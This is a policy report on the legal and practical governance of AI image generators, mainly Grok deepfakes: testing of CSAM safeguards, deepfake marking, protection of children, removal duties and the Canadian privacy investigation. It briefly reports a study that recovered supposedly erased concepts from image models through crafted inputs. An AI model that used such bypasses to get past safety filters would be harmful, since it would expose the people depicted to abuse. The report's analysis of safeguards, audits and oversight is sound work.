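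### When a safety test is itself a crime

The obvious way to test a safeguard is to ask the generator for a forbidden picture, but if the safeguard fails, the tester has made that picture. With child sexual abuse material, this can be a crime even if the tester only wanted to improve the filter and deleted the result immediately.

England and Wales has created a defence for this situation. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government authorise organisations to test whether an AI system can make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. However, Mai and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the defence was not yet operational. The United States has no comparable exemption.

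The EU's ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material allows for a "without right" defence under national law, which INHOPE says can cover authorised testing. A company that tests in several member states would have to check each country's law, because testing authorised in one may be a crime in another.

Safeguards are easier to test with adults, because a company can ask volunteers for photographs and explicit consent, then try to make its own generator produce nude images of them. Since the volunteers have consented, the usual offences and the EU ban don't apply. The company still has to tell them exactly what it will do, protect the results and delete them if someone withdraws. Employees may not feel free to refuse, so the company would do better to recruit outsiders.

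To test safeguards for children, developers have to rely on proxy tests. They might test whether a system recognises children in ordinary clothed photographs, and separately whether it blocks nudity in pictures of consenting adults. But a system that does well on both tests can still fail when the two features occur together. Mai and colleagues warn that proxies may lead researchers to overstate their results or miss important failures, and they want authorised organisations to repeat such tests on real material.

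Some tests avoid the problem because they produce no picture. A company can disconnect the generator, run abusive text requests through its request filter, and count how many get through. This tests only one safeguard, but it is safer and easy enough to repeat after every update. Researchers can also screen add-on files for child sexual abuse material without generating anything. They feed random noise through the model and the add-on, and train a classifier to recognise suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. The method detects a category of content but can't identify add-ons that target a particular woman.

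Given these legal limits, a company's report of no failures involving children may mean that its safeguards worked, that it tested only proxies, or that its lawyers allowed no tests at all. An auditor should ask which is true.

Publishing the results creates another problem. Computer security researchers normally report a weakness privately and wait for the company to fix it. Mai and colleagues point out that no organization coordinates reports about the misuse of image generators, as some do for security flaws, and that the operators of nudification services profit from the weaknesses. A researcher who finds a flaw in Grok can tell xAI, but telling those operators about a flaw in a method for detecting their tools would only help them avoid detection.

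## Inform users and protect children

The signatories of the joint statement, which the Global Privacy Assembly coordinated, ask for "meaningful transparency" about a system's capabilities, safeguards, acceptable uses and the consequences of misuse, as well as age-appropriate information for children and the adults around them. They don't say who should receive the information about the system. Users are the obvious audience, but the person most affected by an image may not be a user.

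### What to tell users

A description of the tool's capabilities is useful if it explains what the tool can do to a real person. In December 2025, for example, X could have told users that anyone could now edit the photographs they posted. Users also need to know what the tool refuses to do, that the company analyses their uploads and that filters sometimes fail. Borderline examples, such as editing a photograph to put a friend in a bikini, make acceptable uses easier to understand. The consequences of misuse include those for the user, which may range from a suspended account to prosecution, and those for the person in the picture.

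The usage policies of three large companies cover this list unevenly.

| | xAI (January 2025) | Google (December 2024) | OpenAI (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Safeguards | Users must respect "guardrails" | Users must not get round safety filters | Users must not get round safeguards |
| Acceptable uses | No pornographic depictions of a person's likeness, no sexualisation of children | No non-consensual intimate imagery or deceptive impersonation, with exceptions for art and education, among others | No non-consensual intimate content, and no realistic likeness without consent if it could mislead |
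| Consequences | Left to the terms of service | Left to the terms of service | Loss of access or other penalties |

All three documents are mainly lists of prohibitions, with no explanation of what the safeguards do. xAI's wording also makes it unclear whether a bikini counts as pornographic. OpenAI describes capabilities and safeguards in separate "system cards", which are thorough but written for specialists. A short notice that appears when someone uploads a photograph of a person would probably reach more users than any of these documents.

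### Telling people who never used the service

Article 13 of the GDPR covers data a company collects from the person the data is about. Article 14 covers data from any other source, so it applies when a user uploads a photograph of a colleague. It also covers the generated image, because the Court of Justice held in *Másdi* (2024) that Article 14 extends to data a controller generates itself from information it got elsewhere.

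The controller has to tell the colleague who it is, why and on what legal ground it uses her data, who receives the data, where it came from and what rights she has. It normally has at most a month to do this, but if it plans to disclose the data to someone else, it must tell her no later than the first disclosure. For a picture that the @Grok account posts in a public thread, the deadline is the moment of posting.

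Article 14 has four exceptions. Under the first, the controller need not inform people who already have the information. Under the second, it need not inform people if doing so would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the aim of the processing. The other two, which do not fit an image generator, cover data that a law expressly requires the controller to obtain or disclose, and data under professional secrecy.

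The operator of a standalone app can usually rely on the disproportionate effort exemption, because it doesn't know who the colleague is and the GDPR doesn't require it to find out just to notify her. The operator must still protect her interests, for instance by publishing the information. A page for non-users should explain what happens to photographs that other people upload and how to object, and should be readable without an account.

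The exception is weaker on a social network. X knows which account posted a photograph and could automatically message the account's owner when someone edits the photograph with Grok. The owner isn't always the person pictured, but is in the case of selfies. X could answer that its privacy policy already gives users the information, and that Article 14 requires a description of the processing, not a notice for each picture. That reading is reasonable for people with an account, but it doesn't help people who have never joined X and appear in someone else's photograph.

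The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that professional users of deepfake tools who are controllers must give this information to the people depicted. Informing people doesn't create a lawful ground for processing their data, so a company can't make a fake nude acceptable by notifying the woman in it.

### The duty to mark generated pictures

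Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark generated images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can recognise them as artificial. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to new systems and since 2 December 2026 to those on the market before August. Grok was already on the market, so xAI had four extra months, at least for existing versions.

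A mark can be either metadata, which is a record attached to the file, or a watermark, which is a slight change to the picture that viewers don't notice. A screenshot removes metadata but may leave a watermark intact. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the Commission has found no single technique that meets the Act's standard, so providers need several layers. They must also give people a way to detect the mark that gives a human-readable result.

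The duty doesn't cover AI that only assists with standard editing, such as adjusting the light in a photograph. It covers free and open-source systems but not a model published on its own, so someone who runs such a model at home may produce pictures with no mark.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower maximum for small and medium-sized companies under the nudification ban also applies here. Jarovsky explains that, for marking, it also covers companies in the next size category.

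According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing the voluntary code, which adds no duties to the Act. By 18 November 2026, the Commission had listed 103 signatories to the section on marking, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney were not on the list. They may still mark their pictures, but they have to justify their own methods and may get more questions from regulators. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Meta's policy chief for Europe, Reinisch (2026), mentions a research demo that helps people check whether a picture came from Meta AI. Such a tool is of limited use to someone who doesn't know which company's generator to suspect.

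### Visible labels, and who escapes them

Article 50(4) of the AI Act also requires deployers to label deepfakes visibly, but only people and organisations that use AI professionally count as deployers. The European Commission says the rule does not cover, for example, private individuals who make deepfakes and spread them on social media. A teenager who posts a fake picture of a classmate therefore has no duty under the Act to label it, though posting it may break other laws.

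A political party does have that duty. If a European party published videos like the Delhi liquor ones, it could use a less obtrusive label if they were evidently satirical. The Commission excludes content from this exception when its nature may be unclear to the audience, and near-perfect realism makes such confusion more likely. The party would also have to consider children and older people in its foreseeable audience, who may be easier to fool.

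It is less clear whether xAI must visibly label what the @Grok account posts. The Commission accepts that one company can be both provider and deployer, and says a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used. xAI runs the account, which suggests it must label deepfakes there. xAI could argue that the user decides what each picture is for.

### Why a mark helps a councillor more than a schoolgirl

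Suppose a generated video of a councillor taking a bribe spreads a week before an election. If the video still carries its generator's mark, a journalist can find it with the detection tool, a platform can add a warning, and the councillor has better evidence than his own denial. If the tool finds no mark, that doesn't prove the video is real, because it may come from a model that doesn't add marks or someone may have removed the mark. But the councillor may be worse off if voters take the missing mark as proof.

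Marking or labelling a fake nude as AI-generated does little to protect the person shown, because the image can humiliate them even when nobody believes it. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes victims who felt humiliated, violated and anxious even when the material was entirely synthetic. It also cites a survey by Thorn, a US child-safety organisation, in which 84% of teenagers and young adults recognised deepfake nudes as harmful to the people shown.

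Marking still has some use here for victims as well as the police. A girl who is being blackmailed can use the mark to show that the picture isn't real, which may weaken the threat. But the European Commission says explicitly that labelling doesn't permit anyone to generate or spread non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

### How many children are affected

Estimates of how many children have had sexualised AI images made of them vary widely. The highest figures come from *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026), an online survey of 557 Americans aged 13 to 17. More than a third said someone had made a sexualised AI image of them without consent, and 33.2% said someone had shared one. Thorn's survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, published in 2025, found a far lower rate.

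Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports an RMIT University-led study of adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites another survey across ten countries.

| Survey | Sample | Reported being a victim |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 557 people aged 13–17 | 36.3% |
| Thorn | 1,200 people aged 13–20 | about 6% |
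| RMIT | over 7,200 adults | 7%, including threats |
| Ten-country survey | over 16,000 people | 2.2% |

Chance alone can't explain Steel's result, because the margin of error for a random sample of 557 is only about four percentage points. The surveys asked different questions at different times, and "sexualised" can cover more than nudity. Teenagers who join online panels may also use these tools more than others do. Until someone repeats the study, the lower figures seem safer for planning, and even 6% would be one or two pupils in a class of 25.

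Figures on children who make such images call for the same caution. In Steel's survey of American teenagers, 55.3% said they had created at least one image with a nudification tool, but that figure covers both consensual and non-consensual use. In Thorn's survey, only about 2% said they had made a deepfake nude of someone else. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, schools have reported pupils using nudification apps, mostly on female peers. The report also cites interviews with 17 US educators who were increasingly worried, but that sample is too small to show how common the problem is.

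In the RMIT survey, men reported the abuse more often than women (10.2% against 3.8%), although women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety. Most targets in the Grok studies were female, but those studies counted public posts, while a survey can also include private threats to release a picture. A company that designs its help pages only for girls may fail to reach many boys.

Reports to hotlines suggest that AI-generated sexual images of children are increasing, but they don't provide a rate. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, some of them showing children under two. Hundreds of British under-18s who reported sexual images of themselves said the images were fake or manipulated, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*.

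### The child in the picture

A generator has to recognise a child in an uploaded photograph without knowing who the child is. Legal definitions of child sexual abuse material often depend on how old the person appears, as Mai and colleagues note, so the generator cannot rely on a user's assurance that the person pictured is 19.

Software that estimates age from a face makes sizeable errors. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that the best program it tested on visa photographs was wrong by 3.1 years on average. If those errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, a service that treats everyone who looks under 18 as a child would treat about 40% of people who have just turned 17 as adults. Raising the threshold would reduce that share, but the service would then treat more adults as children.

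| Treat as a child anyone who looks under | 17-year-olds missed | 22-year-olds treated as children |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40% | 15% |
| 21 | 15% | 40% |
| 25 | 2% | 78% |

Results for ordinary uploads are likely to be worse, because a party snapshot is darker and blurrier than a visa photograph.

A service can best limit the effect of these errors by relying on age estimates as little as possible. If it refuses to undress anyone, it will reject such a request whether the filter estimates a girl's age as 17 or 20. Age then matters only for edits that the service allows for adults, such as changing an outfit or a pose. For anyone who may be a child, it could refuse every change to clothing, body or pose and still allow a new background. It should apply the same rule to a teenager who uploads her own photograph, since a child can't consent to a sexual picture of herself.

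OpenAI went further with the image generator it released in March 2025. At launch, it blocked all edits to realistic photographs of children, and it treated people whose age was unclear as children. Such a rule also blocks harmless edits, such as a father placing his daughter on the moon for a birthday card. That is a real loss, but a company can relax the rule later, when it has evidence about a narrower one.

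### The child who uses the tool

Children need protection from the images a generator shows them and from those other children make with it. The operator can keep a child's results private by default, turn off edits to photographs of people, and exclude the child's pictures from training. It has to know which users are children to apply these settings only to them.

Asking for a date of birth barely affects users' privacy, but it stops almost nobody. Estimating age from a selfie requires an image of every user's face, and the estimates have the errors shown in the table above. Checking an identity document is more accurate, but it carries the same risk of theft as identity checks for consent, and some adults have no such document.

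A company can also infer age from behaviour, as OpenAI began to do in ChatGPT in January 2026. It applies teenage settings to anyone who seems to be under 18, and adults it misjudges can verify their age with a selfie or identity document. Most users never have to show proof of age, but the company has to analyse everyone's activity. The European Commission has designed a less intrusive app that lets people prove they are over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth.

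How intrusive an age check may be depends on what it protects children from. A service that makes sexual content for adults has good reason to demand strong proof of age. A general-purpose generator that refuses to make sexual pictures of real people for anyone has much less reason, and could use a light check with cautious settings when a user's age is uncertain. Some children will pass as adults under any method, so the adult settings have to be safe enough for them too.

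### A policy sentence for a twelve-year-old

Article 12 of the GDPR requires information to be in clear and plain language, particularly for children. The European Commission advises that AI notices for children should be short, appear when they become relevant and give information gradually. The same approach suits rules of use.

xAI's policy forbids "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". Few twelve-year-olds would know what a likeness is, and many would not think of a joke about a classmate as pornography. Many services set their minimum age at 13, but younger children use them anyway. A version for them might read:

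> Don't make pictures of real people with no clothes on, in their underwear or doing sexual things. That means people you know, famous people and you. It's not OK as a joke, and it's not OK even if nobody else sees it. It can be against the law. If someone has made a picture like this of you, you haven't done anything wrong. Tell an adult you trust.

The new text is much longer because it answers the excuses a child is likely to have. It also mentions underwear, which the original doesn't, so the company would have to make sure its filters enforce the stricter rule. The last two sentences are for a child who is a victim and may be reading the rules to find out whether she is in trouble. The notice would work best on the screen where a child uploads a photograph of a person. Before relying on the wording, the company should ask some twelve-year-olds to explain it in their own words.

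### What parents and schools need

*Sexual Deepfakes in Schools and the Challenges of Reporting Abuse* (2026), guidance from the Irish online-safety education service Children of the Digital Age, opens with a pupil who arrives on Monday unaware that a fake sexual picture of them has circulated among classmates all weekend. Some have forwarded it and others have joked about it. The pupil has never taken an intimate photograph, so the usual lesson about not sending nudes would not have helped.

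Adults can't count on children to tell them about online sexual abuse. *Az elkövető gyakran egy ismerős* (Horváth, 2026) summarises research by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol with about 21,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in 21 countries. Among those who had suffered online sexual abuse of any kind, 41% told nobody, and fewer than 1% reported it to the police, a social worker or a helpline. In 57% of cases the child knew the abuser. Parents therefore do better to talk about online abuse before anything happens, and to promise that the child won't lose their phone for speaking up.

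Schools need instructions that staff can follow as soon as such a picture is reported. Under British government guidance, staff should not view, copy, print or share it, and should pass the case to the member of staff responsible for safeguarding. They can write down account names, links and times without saving the picture. Schools should also plan how to deal with the pupil who made it, who is usually a child too and may have committed a crime.

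The operator of an image generator can publish a page for schools that explains in plain terms what the tool can do and names a contact who answers teachers. The page should ask teachers who report an image to send a link or a description and not to attach the image, because a teacher who emails it may be distributing child sexual abuse material.

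## Receive and act on removal requests

Some harmful images will get past any filter, so the people shown in them need a way to have them removed. In the joint statement, which the Global Privacy Assembly coordinated, the regulators say only that organisations should respond "rapidly". Specific deadlines come from separate laws, and a single email can trigger several of them.

### Erasure and objection

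Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand that a controller erase their personal data in certain situations, including when the data has been processed unlawfully. This covers a fake nude because the company had no lawful ground for making it. The woman depicted doesn't have to prove that the picture harmed her.

The right to object, in Article 21, is more useful against pictures that a company could lawfully make. Suppose the company relied on legitimate interests to add a beach background to a photo of three friends. One of them can object for reasons specific to her situation, such as having called in sick that day. She can require the company to restrict use of the picture while it considers whether it has compelling grounds to continue. If it has none, she can have the picture erased.

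The GDPR gives a company one month to tell a person what it has done about their request. The company can take two more months if the request is complex, provided it explains the delay within the first month. But it must erase the data "without undue delay", so a company that left a fake nude online for 29 days before deleting it would probably have broken the law even if it replied on time.

The right to erasure does not apply where keeping the picture is necessary for freedom of expression or a legal claim, among other exceptions, so a councillor could have trouble using it against an obvious satire. PIPEDA has no general right to erasure, but it requires an organisation to amend information that a person shows is inaccurate. Amending can mean deleting, so the rule is well suited to fake images.

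### The 48-hour rules

Under the US Take It Down Act, a platform has 48 hours from a valid request to remove an intimate image. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced this part of the Act since 19 May 2026. Before enforcement began, its chairman wrote to 15 companies, including X, and the agency runs a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests (FTC, 2026).

The Act mainly covers services that primarily provide a forum for users' content. That describes X, but less clearly Grok's standalone app, where people mostly interact with a chatbot. The FTC may read the definition broadly. In May it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, according to MLex's *US FTC warns companies about compliance with TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The FTC raised the lack of a removal process but said the letters were not a formal finding.

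In the UK, section 100 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added a similar duty to the Online Safety Act, the country's law on online platforms and search engines. It has been in force since 29 June 2026.

| | GDPR | US Take It Down Act | UK Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which pictures | Any that are personal data | Intimate images published without consent | Intimate images whose sharing is a crime |
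| Time limit | Without undue delay, with a reply within a month | 48 hours | As soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours |
| Copies | Controller informs recipients and other controllers | Known identical copies | Copies that are the same or substantially the same |
| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $53,088 per violation | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

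The British duty requires platforms to run proportionate systems designed to meet the deadline, so a platform that misses it once has not necessarily broken the law. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, can order a company to take specific steps to meet the duty, and a company that disobeys without a reasonable excuse commits a crime. Ofcom (2026) promised to consult by the end of the year on adding the 48-hour rule to its codes of practice.

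Neither 48-hour rule covers a picture of a clothed woman with fake bruises or a fake video of a councillor taking a bribe. The people depicted have to rely on the GDPR's vaguer standard. In the EU they can also use the Digital Services Act, which requires hosts to let anyone report illegal content and to decide on reports in a timely way, but sets no deadline in hours.

IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn* reports that Hanna Basha, a lawyer who represented the television personality Georgia Harrison, asked why the British limit was 48 hours and not 24 or 12. The question is fair, since India set a 24-hour limit in 2021. A small forum with one volunteer moderator may need the full 48 hours, but X does not, and the words "as soon as reasonably practicable" already require companies that can act faster to do so.

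### From the form to the first decision

Suppose a nurse without an X account hears on a Friday night that the @Grok account has posted an AI-generated image of her undressed in a public thread, made from a photograph on her hospital's website.

A victim must first find where to complain, and Basha says many never do. The removal form should be one click from the picture. It should also be easy to use without an account, as the FTC expects in its guidance, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. It should ask for a link but accept a description if she has none, since people often first see such pictures in a group chat. An automatic reply should give her the time of receipt and a reference number, which the FTC also asks for in its letter to platforms, according to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline for Take It Down Act Compliance*.

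Neither 48-hour rule requires an identity document. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a valid American request needs a signature, enough information to find the picture, a good-faith statement that the person shown did not consent, and contact details. A British report needs much the same, but with declarations instead of a signature, including one that the sender is the person shown or acts for them. Under the GDPR, a company may ask for more proof of identity only if it reasonably doubts who the sender is.

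The company should ask for more proof of identity from someone who wants information about a picture than from someone who wants it removed. An impostor who gets a fake nude taken offline usually gains little, and the company can restore it. Disclosing the prompt, or details of the account behind it, could give that information to a stalker.

The company should sort requests within minutes. If a picture may show a child, the company should cut off access at once. In the US it must also report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and preserve it as evidence. If the picture is an intimate one of an adult, it seems right to hide it before fully examining the claim, because the company can restore the picture later but can't undo the exposure. A disputed political video can stay up until a moderator has watched it.

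### What has to go

Hiding the post deals with only part of the problem, because xAI collects users' uploads and prompts as well as Grok's results.

| What remains | Who can see it | Can the company delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts on the same platform | Anyone | Yes |
| A private result with its own link | Anyone who has the link | Yes, along with the link |
| The uploaded photograph | The user and the company | Yes |
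| The prompt and account records | The user and the company | Yes, but they may be evidence |
| Copies on other websites and phones | Whoever has them | No |
| Whatever a trained model retains | Nobody directly | Not reliably |

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, users can share private results from the standalone app or the chatbot inside X by sending a specific link. One message can send that link to a whole hospital ward, so the company should check that deleting the picture also disables the link.

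The British deadline may also not apply to private results. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that the Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot if its users can't interact with each other, it doesn't search several websites and it doesn't generate pornography. Grok searches the web and lets users share results, so it probably doesn't fit that description, but a simpler image app might. Ministers now have the power to bring such apps under the Act, and the right to erasure applies whether or not the Act covers them.

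Deleting everything immediately can hurt the victim. The nurse may want to sue the man who typed the prompt, and the police may want his account details. The GDPR lets her ask the company to keep data she needs for a legal claim and do nothing else with it. The company should ask what she prefers before it deletes any records, and it should not train on any data it keeps.

Removal requests do not delete copies on the offender's own phone. Section 102 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which is not yet in force, would let courts in England and Wales order people convicted of intimate image offences to delete the images. Disobeying such an order could bring up to five years in prison.

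### Find the copies

Platforms look for copies using hash matching, which compares pictures' digital fingerprints. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, so it misses a copy saved again at slightly lower quality. A perceptual hash describes the picture's rough visual pattern, so similar pictures get similar hashes. PDQ, a perceptual method that Facebook published in 2019, produces a 256-bit hash. Under the threshold suggested in its documentation, two pictures match if no more than 31 of those bits differ.

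Perceptual matching works well on resized or compressed copies, but it can fail if a copy is heavily cropped or has a thick border. It can also miss new versions of a generated image, because a user who repeats the same prompt with the same photograph gets a new picture, whose hash may be nothing like the first picture's. A looser threshold catches more of these variants but also flags more innocent pictures. In the nurse's case, it might flag the hospital's own photograph, because an edit that changes only her clothes can leave most of the pattern intact.

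The generator's operator can do better than an outside platform. If it keeps a hash of each uploaded photograph, even without the photograph itself, it can find everything users have made from the nurse's photograph, including private results, and refuse further edits of it.

The Take It Down Act requires reasonable efforts to find identical copies, but Orrick points out that "reasonable efforts" is unclear. Ofcom's rules are more detailed. Since 30 September 2026, it has expected certain platforms to use hash matching or prove that an alternative works equally well. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) applies this measure to large services with a medium or high risk of intimate image abuse. It also covers high-risk services that mainly host pornography, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly British users.

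These platforms should use perceptual matching, with cryptographic matching as a fallback for video. They must check pictures already on the service as well as new ones, and review the balance between missed copies and false matches at least every six months. The measure covers only content communicated publicly, which probably excludes a Grok result behind a private link.

Ofcom recommends StopNCII, a hash database from the British charity SWGfL. A victim computes the hash on her own device without uploading the picture. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that by 26 October the regulator had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites. Several services were adopting StopNCII's system, and others had blocked British visitors. A block does little to help the nurse, because the picture stays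 online for the rest of the world and for anyone in Britain with a VPN.

Without shared hashes, a victim has to repeat her request on every website. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a peer describes the continuing trauma of the television presenter Christina Trevanion as she tried to get sexual deepfakes of herself removed from the internet. The UK government wants victims to have to report an image only once. According to its *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*, ministers must designate a register that gives internet companies information about such images.

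### Notices, reply and appeal

Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a company that erases a picture must inform everyone to whom it disclosed the picture, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. X can message the accounts that reposted the nurse's picture, but it can hardly message everyone who saw it. A controller that made the picture public must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers, such as websites that copied it, that the nurse wants it erased. These notices should identify the picture by its link and never include the picture itself.

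The reply to the nurse should list what the company deleted, what it kept and why, and which copies it couldn't reach. If the company refuses, it must give reasons within the month and tell her she can complain to a regulator or go to court. In the UK, platforms must also offer an expedited complaints procedure to people who have reported an intimate image. The user who asked for the picture should also be able to appeal, without learning who complained.

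### False and abusive requests

A company that accepts every removal request as true invites abuse. An adult performer's former partner could report pictures that she published herself, or a minister's staff could describe a genuine but embarrassing photograph as a deepfake. In March 2025 President Trump told Congress he intended to use the Take It Down Act for himself too.

The American Act gives platforms little reason to resist a bad request. It protects a platform that removes a picture in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be lawful, and it gives the person who posted the picture no formal way to contest the removal. In a 2016 study, Jennifer Urban and colleagues found that about 28% of the copyright takedown requests they examined raised clear questions about validity. But software had sent most of those requests in bulk. Someone who reports a fake nude of herself is much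 less likely to be mistaken, so the rate for intimate images is probably lower.

British platforms have more discretion to refuse. They can leave a picture up if they consider that it isn't an illegal intimate image, or that the person reporting it is neither the subject nor acting for the subject. The reporter must also declare that the report is true and made in good faith. The March version described in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) does not include this requirement. Ministers can later require particular evidence if people misuse the system.

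A false entry in a hash database is more serious because it can affect every platform that uses the database. StopNCII receives only the hash, so someone could submit the hash of a news photograph. Under Ofcom's measure, a platform must therefore review the first match with any unverified hash before it can rely on automatic removal. It must also take reasonable steps to have wrong hashes removed from the database.

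For intimate pictures, it is on balance better to remove first and check afterwards. A performer whose picture is wrongly removed for two days may lose income, but a quick appeal can restore the picture. A moderator should review a video of a fully clothed minister before removing it, because the complainant may want it offline for two days just before an election.

### Removing a person from a trained model

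Deleting a photograph from the training data doesn't change a model already trained on it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the photograph, but this is far too expensive to do for each request.

Unlearning is faster, and can stop a celebrity's name from producing her face. In 2023 Minh Pham and colleagues tested seven methods of erasing concepts from image generators and recovered supposedly erased concepts from every one, using specially trained inputs and without changing the model's parameters. These methods may still stop casual users, but a company that has used only these methods should not tell someone that it has removed her from the model.

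Even perfect erasure would do little for the nurse, because a user supplied the photograph and Grok can edit another just as well without having been trained on images of her. To prevent this, the company would have to check every upload against a template of her face. The MP Jess Asato has demanded that xAI permanently prevent Grok from generating images of her. xAI could easily block her name in prompts, but stopping edits of uploaded photographs would require the same face check.

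Regulators can order a company to delete an entire model. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures, and the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models lists erasing a model among the measures regulators can impose. Regulators use such orders to punish unlawful training and are unlikely to issue one because of a single person's request.

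### The record of X and xAI

X Corp. told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had removed 126 posts by 6 March 2026. That count reflects only reports from users in Canada, and the nurse isn't a user. The published figure comes without the number of reports or refusals, or the time each removal took, so it can't show whether the system works well. xAI could give no count for the standalone app.

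In June, a WIRED investigation found that Grok was still hosting sexualised AI images of prominent women, months after xAI had promised to crack down. xAI removed the links the journalists had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). The company could evidently delete the images once somebody pointed to them, but it had not found them itself, and most people in such images don't have a journalist looking for them.

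Even a well-run removal team could not have kept up in January. Press estimates put the rate at roughly 6,000 sexualised images an hour, so 288,000 more would have appeared while a platform took the full 48 hours to deal with one report. Not all of them would have been unlawful, so someone would have had to review each one. At three minutes per image, that would have kept 300 moderators busy around the clock. Removal also begins only after somebody has found the image, and by then the colleagues of the person shown may have seen it. Removal therefore can't replace filters at generation, however quickly a company responds to requests.

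## Respond to a regulator's investigation

When filters and removal both fail on a large scale, a data protection authority may investigate the company behind the generator. The Canadian investigation of Grok is the most complete example so far, because the commissioner has published his findings and the companies' responses.

### How the Canadian investigation began

In February 2025, after a complaint, Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, began investigating X Corp.'s use of Canadians' personal information to train AI models. On 14 January 2026 he decided to expand the investigation to cover deepfakes and xAI. He told both companies that day and the public the next, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada expands investigation into social media platform X* (2026). The companies therefore had about a day to prepare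 before the news became public. The June findings cover only sexualised deepfakes and leave the question about training open.

PIPEDA lets the commissioner open a complaint himself if he has reasonable grounds, so nobody shown in the pictures had to complain first. His grounds were the risk of serious harm and the targeting of women and children.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada next had to establish that PIPEDA, the federal private-sector privacy law, applied to two American companies, X Corp. and xAI. The test is whether a company has a "real and substantial connection" to Canada. Both companies had Canadian users and subscribers, applied their terms and privacy policies to them, and sent personal information to and from Canada. xAI alone reported about 1.3 million daily users there. The companies did not need a Canadian office for the law to apply, because the Federal Court had already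 applied PIPEDA to a Romanian website in *A.T. v. Globe24h.com*. An image app with a few thousand paying Canadians would probably meet the test too. It is less clear whether a free foreign app with no Canadian users would meet it when someone abroad uses the app to make a fake nude image of a Canadian.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada relied mainly on the companies' written answers and public sources. It combined both cases in one report because it considered the matter urgent, and it finished in just under five months, although PIPEDA allows a year. Much of the evidence against the companies came from their own privacy policies and risk assessments. A company that withholds such documents risks a fine of up to C$100,000, because obstructing an investigation is an offence.

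### Five recommendations and one refusal

Before publishing anything, the commissioner sent X Corp. and xAI his preliminary findings and recommendations. Responding to preliminary findings is usually a company's best chance to correct factual errors and show that it has fixed the problem. The two companies disagreed with his conclusions on consent and appropriate purpose, and described their newest safeguards.

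| Recommendation | Deadline | Companies' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine on all products until the safeguards are shown to be sufficient | Immediately | No |
| Create a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in new products | Six months | Yes |
| Supply an independent audit of the safeguards | Every year until the issue is resolved | Yes |
| Document regular monitoring for deepfakes that get past the safeguards | Six months | Yes |
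| Report progress on warnings to users, and on better complaint handling and assessments | Three months | Yes |

The companies argued that their new measures made a suspension unwarranted. They had a point about its breadth, since it would also have stopped people from generating landscapes and cartoons. They could have offered to suspend only the editing of photographs of people while they tested the new filters. Instead, they asked the commissioner to trust the safeguards without adequate figures to support them.

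They promised him quarterly reports on the measures they had taken, how well their systems for removing content and handling complaints worked, and their progress on the other recommendations.

The commissioner's verdict was "well-founded", which means that he found a violation. He did not consider the matter resolved. His office has an intermediate category, "well-founded and conditionally resolved", for organisations that commit to carrying out its recommendations and proving that they have. X Corp. and xAI did not receive that verdict, although they accepted four of the five recommendations. A partial suspension and convincing test results might have led to a better verdict.

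### What the commissioner can do now

If the companies received the report on the day he published it, the three-month deadline passed on 11 September 2026 and the six-month deadlines fall on 11 December. He should have received at least one quarterly report by now. Neither he nor the companies appear to have published any of this material, and he does not appear to have announced that the matter is resolved, so outsiders can't tell whether the promises have improved Grok.

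The commissioner cannot fine a company or order it to do anything. "I can't force them to do it," he said of the suspension, as Bryant reports in *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*. He told the same press conference that X was still breaking the law, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. He also came closer to naming a standard than he had in his written findings, saying that halving the violations was not enough and that the number had to fall to "almost zero, if not zero".

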